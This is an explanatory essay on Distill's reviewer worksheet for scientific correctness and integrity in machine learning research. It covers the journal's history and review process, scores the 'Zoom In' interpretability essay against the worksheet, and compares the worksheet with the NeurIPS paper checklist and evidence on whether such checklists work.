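# Distill's "Scientific Correctness and Integrity" Criterion for Reviewing Machine Learning Research

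## What Distill was and how it reviewed articles

Distill was an online scientific journal about machine learning. Chris Olah and Shan Carter of Google Brain founded it and launched it on 20 March 2017. Its editors stopped taking submissions in July 2021. The articles were free web pages, many with interactive diagrams. The editors wrote a short form for reviewers, the Distill Reviewer Worksheet, part of which covers scientific correctness and integrity.

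The launch had wide backing. In *Distill*, the announcement on Google's research blog, Carter and Olah (2017) named OpenAI, DeepMind and YC Research as collaborators and called the journal "an independent organization". In *Distill*, a post published the same day for the investment firm Y Combinator, Nielsen (2017) introduced a steering committee that included him. DeepMind also had a seat on the committee, and Mohamed and King (2017) reported in *Distill* that the company was helping to fund an annual prize for clear explanation. Arvind Satyanarayan, a specialist in data visualization, became an editor in 2018. All the editors were volunteers with research jobs elsewhere. Some sources, including the journal's home page, *Machine Learning Research Should Be Clear, Dynamic and Vivid*, date the journal from 2016 because the editors ran it informally for some months before the launch. The issue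 list in Distill's *Information for Archivists & Librarians* begins in September 2016.

Distill's founders complained that machine learning's many conferences and journals published PDFs, which cannot hold interactive diagrams, and that work published elsewhere did not count towards an academic career. Olah (2017) wrote that readers had opened the explanatory articles on his blog more than two million times, but that he still worried that explaining other people's discoveries was a lesser activity than research.

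Olah and Carter's *Research Debt* (2017) sets out the founders' answer to that worry. Suppose that N researchers are all trying to follow one another's work. Each spends a fixed effort *a* on explaining their own ideas and an effort *b* on understanding each colleague's, so one person's total effort grows roughly as *a* + *bN*. As the group grows, the second term comes to far exceed the first, and people protect themselves by specializing until the field breaks into pieces. Olah and Carter call the explaining that nobody has done "research debt". They argue that doing this explaining takes as much understanding as discovery does, because a good explanation usually changes the idea.

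Distill's editorial update (2018) gives an example. Gabriel Goh was building an interactive diagram for an article on momentum, a standard technique for speeding up model training, when he found gaps in his own understanding of how momentum behaves. This is one case, told by editors with a journal to promote, but it shows how explaining an idea can also test it.

Distill accordingly published a mix of work. Its submission page lists research, exposition, commentary, and "resources and artifacts" such as datasets and tools. Its articles range from a guide to t-SNE (a method for drawing high-dimensional data in two dimensions) to an essay on why AI safety needs social scientists. Much of the original research was on interpretability, the attempt to explain what happens inside a trained model. Some later articles came with notebooks, web pages of live code in which readers could regenerate a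 diagram and then change the experiment. By August 2018 more than 6,000 readers had opened one, about 3% of those who viewed the articles that had them. Most readers therefore relied on someone else to have checked the results.

### The worksheet

External reviewers assessed articles using Distill's worksheet, which has three parts. Under "Advancing the Dialogue", they named the kind of contribution an article made, such as a new result or a better explanation, and scored its significance given its length. Under "Outstanding Communication", they scored structure, writing, diagram style, diagram impact and readability. Under "Scientific Correctness & Integrity", they scored support for claims, candour about limitations, ease of replication or falsification, citation of relevant work, and overall intellectual honesty.

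That makes eleven scores from 1 to 5. The form has no pass mark and no rule for adding up the scores, so the editor would have had to decide what to do with an article that scored high on writing but low on evidence. The editors recommended that authors score their own drafts before submitting. On the submission page, they explained that integrity required accurate results, a high-level description that matched those results, and openness about weaknesses.

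The worksheet is undated, but its date can be estimated. On 11 June 2018 Kent Anderson, a publishing executive and outside critic of Distill, wrote in *Has Google Become a Journal Publisher* (2018), on The Scholarly Kitchen, that Distill's editors had posted a peer review form online for comment and had received very few comments after three weeks. Anderson did not name the form, but the worksheet ends by thanking people who commented on it, so the form was very probably a draft of the worksheet, in circulation from about the third week of May 2018. The surviving text is version 0.3, marked as frozen, and must be somewhat later.

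### From submission to readers' objections

The worksheet was introduced while the editors were still organizing their review procedures. They had reviewed the earliest articles informally, with no official policy. They then adopted a written policy under which editors coached authors at length, and on 14 August 2018 they replaced it with the one that stayed in force for the rest of Distill's run. The August policy was a revision, though it is sometimes taken for the first, and the editors did speak of "formalizing" their review process when they announced it.

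An author first created a repository for the article on GitHub, a site where programmers store code and discuss changes to it. The repository could stay private during review. An editor then made an initial assessment of whether the submission seemed to fit the journal, which took roughly one to four weeks. Distill considered only complete articles and judged them as submitted.

Articles that passed went to peer review, which took another one to three months. The editor chose outside reviewers for the perspectives the article seemed to need. Their comments went into GitHub "issues", which are discussion threads attached to a repository, and the authors replied there. On publication the editors made the whole repository public, so anyone could read the reviewers' objections and see what the authors had changed in response. Few journals made this much of their review process public. When the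 editors rejected an article, its authors decided whether to release the reviews, so outsiders can learn much less about how Distill reviewed the articles it rejected.

Readers could still open new issues after publication, which moderators screened. If an author left a significant issue unanswered, the editors could display it in the article's margin. People reading the article would see the objection there, whereas they often miss a letter to the editor or a critical paper published elsewhere. But the editors did not have to display it, and the process depended on a reader caring enough to check the article. Editorials, commentary and invited pieces could skip peer review if the editors marked them as not peer reviewed.

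Conflicts of interest came up constantly, because few people both did machine learning research and wanted to write in this way. Editors had to disclose prior relationships with authors, and could take no part in reviewing articles they had written or could not judge objectively. In those cases, the other editors appointed an "acting editor", a member of the relevant research community at arm's length from the authors, and recorded that person's name in the review log, which became public if the article was published. Before August 2018, the editors had found such people through the steering committee, with much help from the researcher Ian Goodfellow, but they needed them so often that they wanted a way to do it without bothering the committee.

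### What it cost

By August 2018, seventeen months after the launch, Distill had published 12 papers. Coaching authors could take an editor 20 to 80 unpaid hours per article, and authors often spent more than 100 hours. The editors had also not managed to award the prize, which had received 59 submissions, some of them whole lecture series.

Greydanus (2020), in *The Paths Perspective on Value Learning*, reported that writing and reviewing his article each took about twice as long as they would have for a conference paper. He threw away the draft and started again a couple of times. He still recommended the experience, saying it makes the author a better researcher, and credited the editors with spending a lot of time teaching him.

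The August 2018 policy cut back that teaching. The editors reported that they were far over capacity. They also said that some of them had coached authors whose articles they later had to accept or reject, and had then been unable to decide, so some authors waited a long time for an indecisive review. The editors dropped the mentorship policy but kept the standards. They also chose to keep Distill small because they thought it served the field by example, which depended more on quality than volume. Its papers had averaged 23 citations each, though the editors called this a somewhat unfair basis for comparison with larger journals.

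### Editors as authors

Anderson objected mainly to who had written those papers. Of 26 author credits up to June 2018, 21 belonged to Google employees and 12 to editors of the journal. The editors' credits were six for Olah, five for Carter and one for Satyanarayan, whose article appeared two months before he became an editor. Google owned the web domain. Anderson could find no sign that the "independent organization" existed as a legal entity, and the editors did not answer his email. He advised separating the journal from Google and giving it an editorial board. Stephen Downes, a writer on online learning, replied that The Scholarly Kitchen largely represents publishing companies and that readers already took Distill seriously without these changes.

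Downes was right about the readers, but popularity has no bearing on whether a conflict of interest exists. In Distill's list of articles, 8 of the 12 papers published by August 2018 have at least one of the three editors as an author, compared with 5 of the 18 entries after that date, counting each multi-part "thread" as one. The drop was partly deliberate. The editors later disclosed that they had held back several of their own articles to avoid criticism, although they thought readers would have benefited from them.

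The editors disagreed with their critics. In Distill's hiatus statement (2021), they replied that people who enjoy making such articles are rare, that the editors were naturally among them, and that for every critic there were probably many silent and happy readers. They argued that if a journal's structure makes a public good look like corruption, the structure may be at fault. This is a fair defence of the articles' value, but the safeguards for their correctness were the acting editors and the public review logs. The editors could have emphasized these safeguards more in their own defence.

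Coaching made the distinction between editors and authors even less clear. An editor who spent tens of hours on an article had often done an author's share of the work, and authors sometimes offered co-authorship. Accepting was fair to the editor but created a conflict of interest for the journal. Greydanus's article lists Olah as second author, and Greydanus credits Olah as one of the editors who taught him the craft.

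### The hiatus

On 2 July 2021, Distill's editorial team announced a one-year pause, "which may be extended indefinitely". Several volunteers had burned out, which the team attributed partly to incompatible goals. They wanted to mentor authors but also had to reject some, and they wanted to publish their own work and also run an independent venue. Review had become slow and ordinary, and they were no longer sure it was worth the authors' time.

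Distill's editors had also stopped believing in the founding idea that a journal would win academic credit for explanations and interactive work. After four years, their impression was that liberal institutions respected good work wherever it appeared and that conservative ones had not changed their position. There were not more articles of this kind because they take a lot of work and require a rare mix of scientific and design skill.

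The statement then turns to peer review in general. The editors granted that journal review can stop misinformation and irreproducible results, save readers' time and give junior researchers feedback, but they doubted that it does these things well enough to justify the time and effort. They were unsure how well reviewers catch errors, and they noted that most papers are read by only a handful of specialists, the same people journals ask to review them. They would rather have concentrated the effort on papers that are important or in dispute. They had seen reviewers work far harder than usual on Distill's discussion articles, such as the 2019 exchange over adversarial examples, because the result mattered and the public could see their contribution.

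For most other papers they recommended self-publication, which means releasing research without a journal's approval. Authors could use one-off websites or a shared archive for web articles, which did not yet exist but would resemble arXiv, the server where physicists and machine learning researchers post their papers. Self-publication is fast and lets authors choose the format. A standalone website can also give collaborators the neutral ground that Distill had offered, whereas an article on one person's or organisation's blog may seem to belong mainly to the blog's owner. The strongest argument is about incentives. In journal review, the authors have the most at stake and the least control, while overworked reviewers have no reason to hurry. When authors ask colleagues for comments before release, they organise the process quickly, and the colleagues concentrate on helping because they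 don't have to decide whether the article gets published.

But those colleagues know the author, and Distill's own rules had called for disclosing such relationships and, in serious cases, bringing in an acting editor. A friendly reader may well find more mistakes than a tired stranger, but it is much less certain that they will insist the central claim is unsupported when the author can ignore the advice and publish anyway. The editors gave no figures for errors caught or missed under either arrangement, so their case rests on their experience of running one small journal for five years. They did allow that a central, journal-like body probably still has a lasting role for a few kinds of article.

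The pause became indefinite. Papers already under review could still appear, and the last issue dates from September 2021. Oderinwale (2025), in *Distilling Research at Scale*, found that no successor had taken the journal's place.

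## Scoring a paper on Distill's five questions

Distill has closed, but anyone can still use its worksheet. The editors opened the integrity criterion with a line from the physicist Richard Feynman, who described scientific integrity as "a kind of leaning over backwards" in a graduation address at Caltech. The address is worth reading before the worksheet to understand the purpose of the five questions.

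In *Cargo Cult Science*, Feynman (1974) described research that has every outward form of science but gets nowhere. He thought it usually lacked a habit that teachers hope students will pick up without being taught. In his view, experimenters should report everything they can think of that might make their experiment invalid, including other possible causes of the result, and which causes they ruled out and how. People who propose a theory should report the facts that disagree with it, and the theory should get something right beyond the facts that suggested it.

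Feynman's example of falling short is an advertisement that said Wesson Oil doesn't soak through food. That is true, but at one temperature no oil soaks through food, and at another they all do, including Wesson. The advertiser gave people the false impression that this oil was special without telling a lie. Feynman wanted scientists to take responsibility for the impression they give as well as the facts they state.

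This is awkward for a reviewer because Feynman was addressing the people who did the work, who know about the failed runs and the explanations they dropped. A reviewer knows only what the authors wrote down. A paper often contains enough to justify a low score, but a high score always rests partly on trust. Reviewers can learn more of what was left out by asking the authors what else they tried.

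### Support for claims

On the worksheet's first question, reviewers score whether the claims are well supported, including whether the experiments are well designed and fairly interpreted. Distill also welcomed "thoughtful conjecture" as long as authors clearly presented it as such.

A reviewer can start by copying out each claim in the abstract, finding the experiment behind it, and asking what that experiment would have shown if the claim were false. If the results would have been much the same, the support is weak, however clean the data. A paper whose central claim has such weak support deserves a 1 or a 2. For a 5, the authors should have tested the obvious rival explanations and worded the claim to allow for any they could not rule out.

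Feynman's model of good design was a 1937 rat experiment that he attributed to a man named Young. Young wanted rats to learn to enter the third door along from wherever he released them, but they kept going back to the door where the food had been last time, although the doors looked alike. He repainted the doors, masked the smell of the food and covered the corridor so that the rats couldn't steer by the laboratory lights, but they could still tell which door it was. He finally found that they were recognizing it by the sound of the floor, and when he set the corridor in sand they had to learn the task. Each change ruled out one rival explanation, and without the last change he would have misread what the rats were doing.

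Papers that seem to pass this question often fail because of their wording. The experiments may be sound, but the abstract's claims may be broader than any of them supports, which is the Wesson Oil problem again. Or a paper may properly label a conjecture in the introduction, then treat it as an established result in the discussion. The reviewer has to follow the claim through the paper to notice the change.

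### Limitations, and who can understand them

In its question about limitations, the worksheet unusually has reviewers judge how easily a lay person would understand them. This fits Feynman's address, which also covers honesty toward lay people. A friend of his who worked on cosmology was going on the radio and wondered how to explain the applications of his work. Feynman told him there weren't any. The friend worried about losing support for the research, and Feynman thought it "kind of dishonest" to keep quiet for that reason.

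A limitations section scores low if it consists of remarks that would fit any paper, such as that the authors used one dataset and that others should try more. In a high-scoring section, the authors name the conclusion at risk and the circumstances in which it would fail. A long list of harmless limitations is hard to score because it can look frank while leaving out the serious one. Before reading the authors' list, a reviewer can guard against this by writing down the two worst problems they see.

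Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues gave a good example in *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018), a Distill article about interactive displays for looking inside an image classifier. They called the displays speculative in the introduction and ended with a section on how far to trust them. They also disclosed that they had picked their model, GoogLeNet, because its neurons seemed unusually meaningful, so the displays may look better on it than they would on most models. They supplied code for trying others.

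### Replication and falsification

Reviewers next score how easy it would be to replicate "(or falsify)" the results. The form lists precise explanation, interactive diagrams, notebooks and open-source code as examples of what helps. These mostly help with replication. To falsify a claim, a reader also needs to know what result would count against it, and authors can publish perfect code for a claim that no result could contradict.

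For the replication half, Distill's editors wanted readers to move easily from reading an article to running new experiments. Their 2018 update described a spectrum between the two, with interactive diagrams and in-browser notebooks as intermediate steps. They called this goal "active reproducibility", meaning that reproducing the work should be convenient as well as technically possible. Readers could open a notebook from the diagram it belonged to, without installing anything, and sometimes run a new experiment within minutes. Only about 3% of readers of articles with notebooks opened one, and some of them may not have run it, but a single careful reader can find a mistake.

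A notebook reruns the authors' code, usually on their own model, so it will reproduce any errors they made along with their diagram. An independent repetition is a stronger test. Feynman recommended one when he told a psychology student to repeat an earlier experiment in her own laboratory before changing its conditions, but her professor refused because someone had already done it.

In 2019 Distill showed what can happen when people do repeat a paper's work. The paper was "Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features", which Andrew Ilyas and colleagues at MIT had published that May. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, usually too slightly for a person to notice, so that a model misclassifies it. The MIT group altered training images until a classifier assigned each one to a different class, then labelled each image with that class. The resulting dataset looks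 mislabelled to a person, but models trained on it could classify ordinary images. The group concluded that the alterations contain "non-robust features", patterns that people can't see but that do predict the class.

The idea has an exact form. As Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, restates it, a feature is a function *f* that turns an input *x* into a number, scaled to have mean zero and variance one. It is useful if *f*(*x*) correlates strongly with the label *y*. Its robust usefulness is

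E[ inf<sub>‖δ‖ ≤ ε</sub> *y* · *f*(*x* + δ) ],

the correlation that remains after an adversary has made the most damaging change δ of size at most ε. A useful, non-robust feature does well on the ordinary measure and badly on this one. The claim that such features exist was open to falsification, because if the alterations had been meaningless noise, a model trained on the relabelled images should have done no better than chance on real ones.

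Distill's editors invited other researchers to test the paper and published six comments with the authors' replies. *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) reports that some commenters spent weeks on it. Gabriel Goh and Preetum Nakkiran, both sceptical at first, each rebuilt the relabelling experiment independently and got the original result. Nakkiran found that the result held under many variations. He also confirmed part of a second experiment, in which models trained on a filtered dataset became harder to fool. He used the MIT group's filtered dataset, so he tested the training but not the filtering. No attempt at replication failed, which matters a good deal in a field where researchers test their own defences and can easily make one look good by attacking it weakly.

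The commenters then questioned the interpretation. The MIT group had run the relabelling experiment in two versions, one with random new labels and one with labels assigned by a fixed rule. In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) examined whether ordinary, robust features had leaked into the altered images and produced the effect. He found that leakage contributed a little in the random version and found no sign of it in the fixed-rule version. The MIT group replied that this worry was one of their reasons for designing the fixed-rule version, in which the visible content of an image teaches the model the wrong answer. Eric Wallace got a similar effect without adversarial alterations, by training models on another model's mistakes. The MIT group welcomed this as a sign that the phenomenon is broad. Wallace's result also suggests that the original result may be one case of a more general effect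 of learning from wrong labels, which replication alone would not have revealed.

Nakkiran (2019) made the sharpest challenge in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, building adversarial examples that are quirks of the classifier and teach a new model nothing about real images. The authors replied that this fitted their thesis, since they had argued only that non-robust features exist and give rise to adversarial examples. That is a fair defence of the thesis, but it doesn't justify the title well, because most people will read the title as a statement about all adversarial examples. A reviewer using the worksheet could give this paper a 5 for replication and still take a point off for support. In *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) conceded that the comments had shown that parts of their exposition needed to be clearer.

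*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) also went through ordinary review at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference. In the published reviews, the first reviewer asked sensible questions, such as how the authors avoided overfitting. Most reviewers have time to do little more than ask. Distill's commenters were experts whom the editors had approached or people already working on the problem, and few papers will ever attract that much attention. For other papers, the reviewer has to estimate how easy a replication would be without attempting one.

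### Relevant work

On citations, reviewers score whether the authors cite relevant work, and the form allows a narrow scope if the authors make it clear. Rather than count references, reviewers should look for papers that would change how a reader takes the result, such as an earlier failure to find the effect or a known fault in the method. To score high, authors should tell the reader what opposing papers found. Authors who cite only researchers who agree with them should score low, even if they cite eighty papers.

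Papers about method are the easiest to leave out. Feynman looked into what happened to Young's work and found that later experimenters neither cited him nor put their corridors on sand. Feynman thought people who wanted results about rats passed over the work because Young had discovered how to study rats rather than anything about rats themselves.

### Honesty and hygiene

Last, reviewers consider all factors and score "strong intellectual honesty and scientific hygiene". The earlier questions cover most of this, but reviewers still have to judge whether the paper as a whole gives a true impression and whether its authors scrutinized the results they liked as closely as the ones they didn't.

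Feynman told the story of Robert Millikan's measurement of the electron's charge, which came out a little too low because Millikan used a wrong value for the viscosity of air. Later values rose gradually over the years instead of jumping to the right one. When physicists got a number well above Millikan's, they looked for a mistake and found one, and when they got a number close to his, they looked less hard. Nobody in the story lied, so "hygiene" is a useful word for what was missing. A machine learning author does the same thing by rerunning only the disappointing experiments. A reviewer can ask how many runs there were and when the authors decided which ones to exclude. Papers can pass this question on tone alone, since a modest style is easy to adopt.

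### An example: "Zoom In"

*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) is a good test because it is deliberately speculative. It claims that features are the fundamental units of neural networks, where a feature is a direction in a layer's activation space and often a single neuron. It also claims that the weights connecting features form understandable "circuits", and that similar features and circuits appear across different models. Distill published the essay in a "thread" of short articles, which it described as early-stage exploratory research, so it would be unfair to demand the completeness of a full paper. The scores that follow are the writer's own, not a Distill reviewer's.

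The paper scores 4 on support for claims. Its best evidence concerns neurons in an image classifier, InceptionV1, that seem to detect curves, and it gives seven arguments that they do. Images optimized to excite the neurons contain curves, as do the photographs that excite them most. The neurons respond as expected to synthetic curves, and when an image is rotated, one neuron stops firing as the next in the family starts. The other three arguments concern weights. The incoming weights form a recognizable procedure for detecting curves, later neurons use the output to detect circles and spirals, and neurons with weights set by hand to follow the same procedure behave much like the originals. The paper concedes that some rare other stimulus might also make these neurons fire. This is strong work on one family of neurons, but the belief that most neurons are understandable rests on "thousands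 of hours" of study that the reader can't inspect. The paper calls its three claims "deliberately speculative", as the worksheet requires for conjecture. Without that label, the score would be a 2 or a 3.

"Zoom In" scores 4 on limitations. It warns that it may be painting too rosy a picture, and it describes a neuron that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. It explains, in terms anyone can follow, that if a neuron with five meanings feeds another with five, there are in effect 25 connections to untangle. It also calls its evidence for similarity across models anecdotal, since that evidence is a couple of simple features seen in several image classifiers. But it doesn't estimate how many neurons have mixed meanings, and it omits something at least three of its authors knew. Olah, Carter, Schubert and others had chosen the same model, InceptionV1 (also called GoogLeNet),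 two years earlier because its neurons seemed unusually meaningful. Their view of the model may have changed since, and finding curve detectors in other models makes the problem less serious, but this is still the kind of detail Feynman wanted reported.

*Zoom In* scores 3 for replication and falsification. It argues that circuits are "very much falsifiable", because anyone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what will change when they edit its weights. That is an excellent test, but the paper puts off applying it to its most elaborate example, a circuit for recognizing dogs' heads, and leaves much of the detail on curves to later articles. The broad claims are harder to test. They are offered partly as advice about how to study networks, and no particular number of neurons that nobody can explain would refute the claim that features are "fundamental". An early reader, in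 a forum post also titled *Zoom In*, praised the essay for its specific and testable claims, which is accurate for the claims about circuits but too generous for the broad ones.

The paper scores 5 for relevant work. The authors acknowledge that others had already suggested versions of two of their claims. A long note sets out the case against the claims, including research that found that image classifiers rely mainly on texture and that interpretable neurons matter less than uninterpretable ones. The reference list also includes the MIT paper on adversarial examples.

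The paper scores 4 for honesty and hygiene. The authors open with three claims about cells that the biologist Theodor Schwann made in 1839, and point out that the third was badly wrong and that one of theirs may be too. Few authors volunteer such a comparison. But their historical parallels, including the microscope and X-ray crystallography, are all methods that succeeded, which might leave a reader more confident than the evidence allows. They also don't say why they chose InceptionV1, which counts against them here too.

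### What the form leaves open

That last deduction shows a flaw in the worksheet, which can count the same fault twice. The essay lost a point for limitations because of its choice of model, and that choice also contributed to the point it lost for honesty. Reproducibility can be counted twice too, since Distill's editors called it a critical component of "scientific hygiene" and the form has a separate score for it. A reviewer can reduce the double counting by using the final score only for matters the other four don't cover, but this conflicts with the instruction to consider "all factors."

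Distill also never defined what a 2 or a 4 means, so two reviewers could agree on every fault in "Zoom In" and still differ by a point on each question. Some questions combine two things that a paper can do unequally well, as "Zoom In" does with replication and falsification, and a 3 might mean middling on both or good on one and bad on the other. Adding up the scores makes matters worse. "Zoom In" gets 20 out of 25 here, but a paper with a 1 for support, a 4 for limitations and 5s for everything else would also get 20, and no editor should publish that paper.

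The nearest thing to a definition would be precedent, since Distill made its reviews of published articles public. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) lists three anonymous reviews at the end. Ecosyste.ms' index of the article's GitHub discussions, *distillpub/post--multimodal issues and pull requests*, has entries for the reviews, an author response and an editorial decision. Readers kept checking the article after publication, but they were mostly proofreading it. Judging by their titles, six of the ten later entries are about typos or spelling.

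Other organisations have tried to define their scores more precisely. The Unjournal, which commissions public evaluations of research, tells evaluators in its *Guidelines for evaluators* to give some scores as percentiles, where 50 means that half the papers in a reference group are worse on that criterion. Evaluators also give a range that they are 90% sure contains the right score, so that an editor can tell a confident 50 from a guess. This would improve Distill's form, though it would take reviewers more time. But a percentile only ranks a paper against others, so in a field where most claims are poorly supported, a paper with unsupported claims can still rank high.

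There is also a good case for leaving the levels vague. If a 5 for replication had required open code, a purely theoretical article could never have earned one, and Distill wanted essays and explanations as well as experiments. Authors can also use exact rules to work out the least they can get away with. Hullman (2026), in *Stop Treating Metascientific Heuristics as Quality Filters in AI Review*, makes a related argument about automated checks for qualities such as reproducibility and preregistration. She accepts that such checks can help reviewers, and that some detect necessary conditions for sound work, such as the absence of fake citations. But she objects to filtering papers by them as though passing were enough to show that the work is sound, when the theory behind many of the checks is incomplete or disputed.

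That argument also applies to people filling in forms. It supports letting reviewers decide what a 4 means, as long as they explain their decision. The worksheet has a space for comments under the integrity scores. A reviewer who gives a 3 for replication should say there whether the problem is missing code or a claim that nothing could refute, because the authors can add missing code in an afternoon.

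## How the NeurIPS checklist compares, and whether such forms work

Distill published only about thirty articles, so few people used its worksheet. Thousands of authors fill in the NeurIPS checklist every year. The checklist partly overlaps with Distill's integrity criterion, but authors answer the questions about their own papers.

### Origin and present form

NeurIPS introduced the checklist in 2021. In *Introducing the NeurIPS 2021 Paper Checklist*, that year's programme chairs, Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2021), traced it to a reproducibility checklist from 2019 and a compulsory statement about each paper's effects on society from 2020. Authors had told the chairs that they wanted more guidance on responsible research and more freedom in how to discuss it. The chairs put the questions in the paper template so that authors would notice them while still writing.

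The 2026 version has 16 questions, each answered yes, no or n/a. NeurIPS warns authors that it will "desk reject" any paper without the checklist, meaning reject it before review. Reviewers see the answers and treat them as one factor in their evaluation. The conference publishes the final checklist with the paper, though in 2021 authors could leave it out of an accepted paper. A "no" is generally not a reason for rejection if the authors justify it, for example by explaining that error bars would have taken too much computing. An "n/a" can mean either that the question doesn't apply or that the information isn't available. A reviewer should find out which, because the second is closer to a "no".

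The official texts differ on some details. On the guidelines page a justification is optional, but the template, as printed in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026), calls for one or two sentences even for "n/a". Wielinga (2026), in *Evaluating the Ability of Large Language Models to Classify Scientific Papers*, reprints a version of the guidelines with a warning that reviewers will look unfavorably on a "no" on claims or on reproducibility. Authors who have read that warning have a reason to answer "yes". The guidelines page had no such warning in April 2026.

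### Matching the questions

NeurIPS gives its reviewers instructions separate from the checklist, and some of Distill's questions have a counterpart only in those instructions. Reviewers score quality, clarity, significance and originality from 1 to 4, and the reviewing guidelines explain what each covers (NeurIPS, 2026). The review form is in the main track handbook, along with the rules for authors (NeurIPS, 2026).

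| Distill's question | Nearest item on the NeurIPS checklist | Nearest point in the instructions to reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Support for claims | 1: the abstract and introduction accurately reflect the paper's contributions and scope | Quality: sound methods and well-supported claims |
| Candour about limitations | 2: the paper discusses its limitations | A separate question on the review form, without a score |
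| Ease of replication or falsification | 4, 5, 6 and 8: reproducibility, code and data, experimental details, computing resources | Clarity: an expert could reproduce the results. Nothing on falsification |
| Citation of relevant work | None. Item 12 covers credit for code, data and models | Originality: relevant citations show what is new |
| Overall intellectual honesty | None | Quality: authors are "careful and honest" about strengths and weaknesses |

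The checklist has no question about honesty, probably because no author would answer "no" to it. The phrase "careful and honest" comes from the reviewing guidelines, in one of five questions under Quality. Reviewers give all five a single score, so a technically strong paper that hides its weaknesses might lose very little. Distill's worksheet scored honesty separately, so an editor could see if a reviewer had given it a 1.

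On citations, authors confirm only that they have credited the people whose code, data or models they used. They could do that and still ignore every paper that found the opposite result.

### Differences that matter

Authors answer the NeurIPS checklist, while reviewers answer Distill's form, so NeurIPS questions the people who know about any failed runs. The best example is the item on computing resources, where authors should say whether the whole project used more computing than the reported experiments, for instance on preliminary or failed ones. This is the closest either form comes to asking how many runs there were. If a project used ten times the computing that the reported experiments needed, a reviewer has good reason to ask what happened in the rest. The drawback is that authors want their paper accepted, so they have more reason than reviewers to flatter it.

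The two forms also set different standards for claims. The NeurIPS item deals with a common fault, abstracts that claim more than the experiments show. But a badly designed experiment can pass if the abstract describes its results accurately. Reviewers using Distill's worksheet also judged the experiment's design.

Yes-or-no answers work well for some questions, such as whether a paper has error bars. They work less well for limitations, because a section full of harmless remarks gets the same "yes" as a frank one, whereas Distill's reviewers could give the first a 2 and the second a 5. NeurIPS acknowledges that the answer is often more nuanced than yes or no and invites authors to elaborate. For the limitations item, "n/a" means that the paper has no limitations, which can be true of only a few papers.

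Distill welcomed labelled conjecture, whereas the NeurIPS checklist allows "aspirational goals" as motivation, provided the authors make clear that they haven't reached them. A goal is something the authors hope to do, while a conjecture is something they think is true. "Zoom In" conjectures that similar circuits appear across different models, and the checklist has no obvious place for that kind of claim.

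NeurIPS sets a minimum standard for replication. Authors don't have to release code, but they must offer some reasonable way to reproduce the work. If the model is closed, other researchers should still have "some path to reproducing or verifying the results", and access for registered users can be enough. Distill's reviewers scored how easy the work was to replicate. A company that lets outsiders query its model but not inspect its weights could answer "yes" on the NeurIPS checklist and deserve a 2 from Distill, especially if its claims are about what happens inside the model.

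Both forms encourage candour about limitations. NeurIPS tells reviewers to reward authors for it rather than punish them. This is a good instruction but hard to follow, because the same reviewers give an overall score from 1 to 6, and the handbook gives "limited evaluation" as an example of a reason to reject a borderline paper. An author who admits to testing on one dataset gives reviewers that reason. Distill scored candour separately, so a frank author got visible credit for it, even if the admission lowered another score.

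Several NeurIPS items have no equivalent on the worksheet. Authors state whether they report error bars, what variation the bars capture, and whether they show a standard deviation or a standard error. They also answer questions about research ethics, the licences of the code and data they used, safeguards on risky releases, the treatment and pay of human participants, and any important use of language models in the method. The item on error bars would have helped Distill's reviewers most, because without a prompt a reviewer might well give a 5 for support to a result from a single training run.

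### Negative results and untested ideas

For 2026, NeurIPS also changed how reviewers should read its criteria. Authors choose one of five contribution types, and nobody can change the choice after submission. Most papers will be "General". The other types are "Theory", "Use-Inspired", "Concept & Feasibility" and "Negative Results".

NeurIPS expects a negative-results paper to analyze its finding in depth, not just report that an experiment didn't work. The analysis may combine "conceptually-informed conjectures" with careful experiments. The finding must contradict something that many people believe, but the paper doesn't have to propose a remedy. Surprising failures can therefore be published at the conference, though a well-run experiment that fails to confirm a minor result probably still wouldn't be.

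Concept and feasibility papers present a highly original idea that is too large for one paper to validate. Authors must still support their claims strongly, and under the guidelines, partly supported ideas belong in workshops. The category may therefore exclude essays such as "Zoom In", even though they seem to fit its description. Distill was more permissive about partly supported ideas.

### Whether forms change what authors report

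Research on such forms goes back to the NeurIPS reproducibility programme of 2019. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (Pineau and Vincent-Lamarre, 2020) describes how the programme combined a code submission policy, a community-wide challenge to reproduce papers, and the first checklist. *From Guidelines to Practice* (2026) reports that over 75% of papers had reproducibility materials. Papers with higher checklist scores also got better reproducibility ratings from reviewers and were more likely to be accepted.

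NeurIPS introduced the three measures together, so it is hard to tell how much the checklist contributed. Careful authors probably both write better papers and fill in forms more fully. The ratings were also reviewers' opinions. *From Guidelines to Practice* makes a similar criticism of research on checklists in general, which it says mostly measures how well papers report their methods and rarely whether anyone could reproduce the results.

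In *Reproducibility in NLP*, Magnusson, Smith and Dodge (2023) analysed 10,405 anonymous responses to a similar checklist at natural language processing (NLP) conferences. After the checklist was introduced, authors reported more about efficiency, validation results and training settings. Only 46% of submissions claimed to release their code, but reviewers rated those 8% higher for reproducibility, the largest difference for any item. Submissions with more "yes" answers were also accepted more often. This may only be because good papers meet more of the checklist's items, but an author who sees the figures will be tempted to answer "yes" even if the organizers promise not to penalize "no".

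### Whether the answers are true

An author who invented their results could still answer "yes" to every question on the NeurIPS checklist. *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (2026) makes this argument and concludes that the checklist "verifies intention, not execution". But a dishonest author's "yes" doesn't verify their intentions either. Most false answers, though, probably come from haste rather than dishonesty.

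There is good evidence that authors fill in such checklists hastily. *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?* (Jinnath and Zhao, 2026) examined 73,922 answers from papers accepted at EMNLP 2025, a large language-processing conference. The conference's reviewing body, ACL Rolling Review, based its checklist largely on the 2021 NeurIPS one and two others. In the main track, 44.9% of the justifications for a "no" were poor or in bad faith, usually because they were very short or empty. In 6% of checklists, the answer to a main question contradicted the answers to its sub-questions, and 53% of authors dismissed the potential risks of their work. A "no" with an empty justification may well be more truthful than a confident "yes", however, and because Jinnath and Zhao studied the answers and their justifications, they can show carelessness but not how many answers were false.

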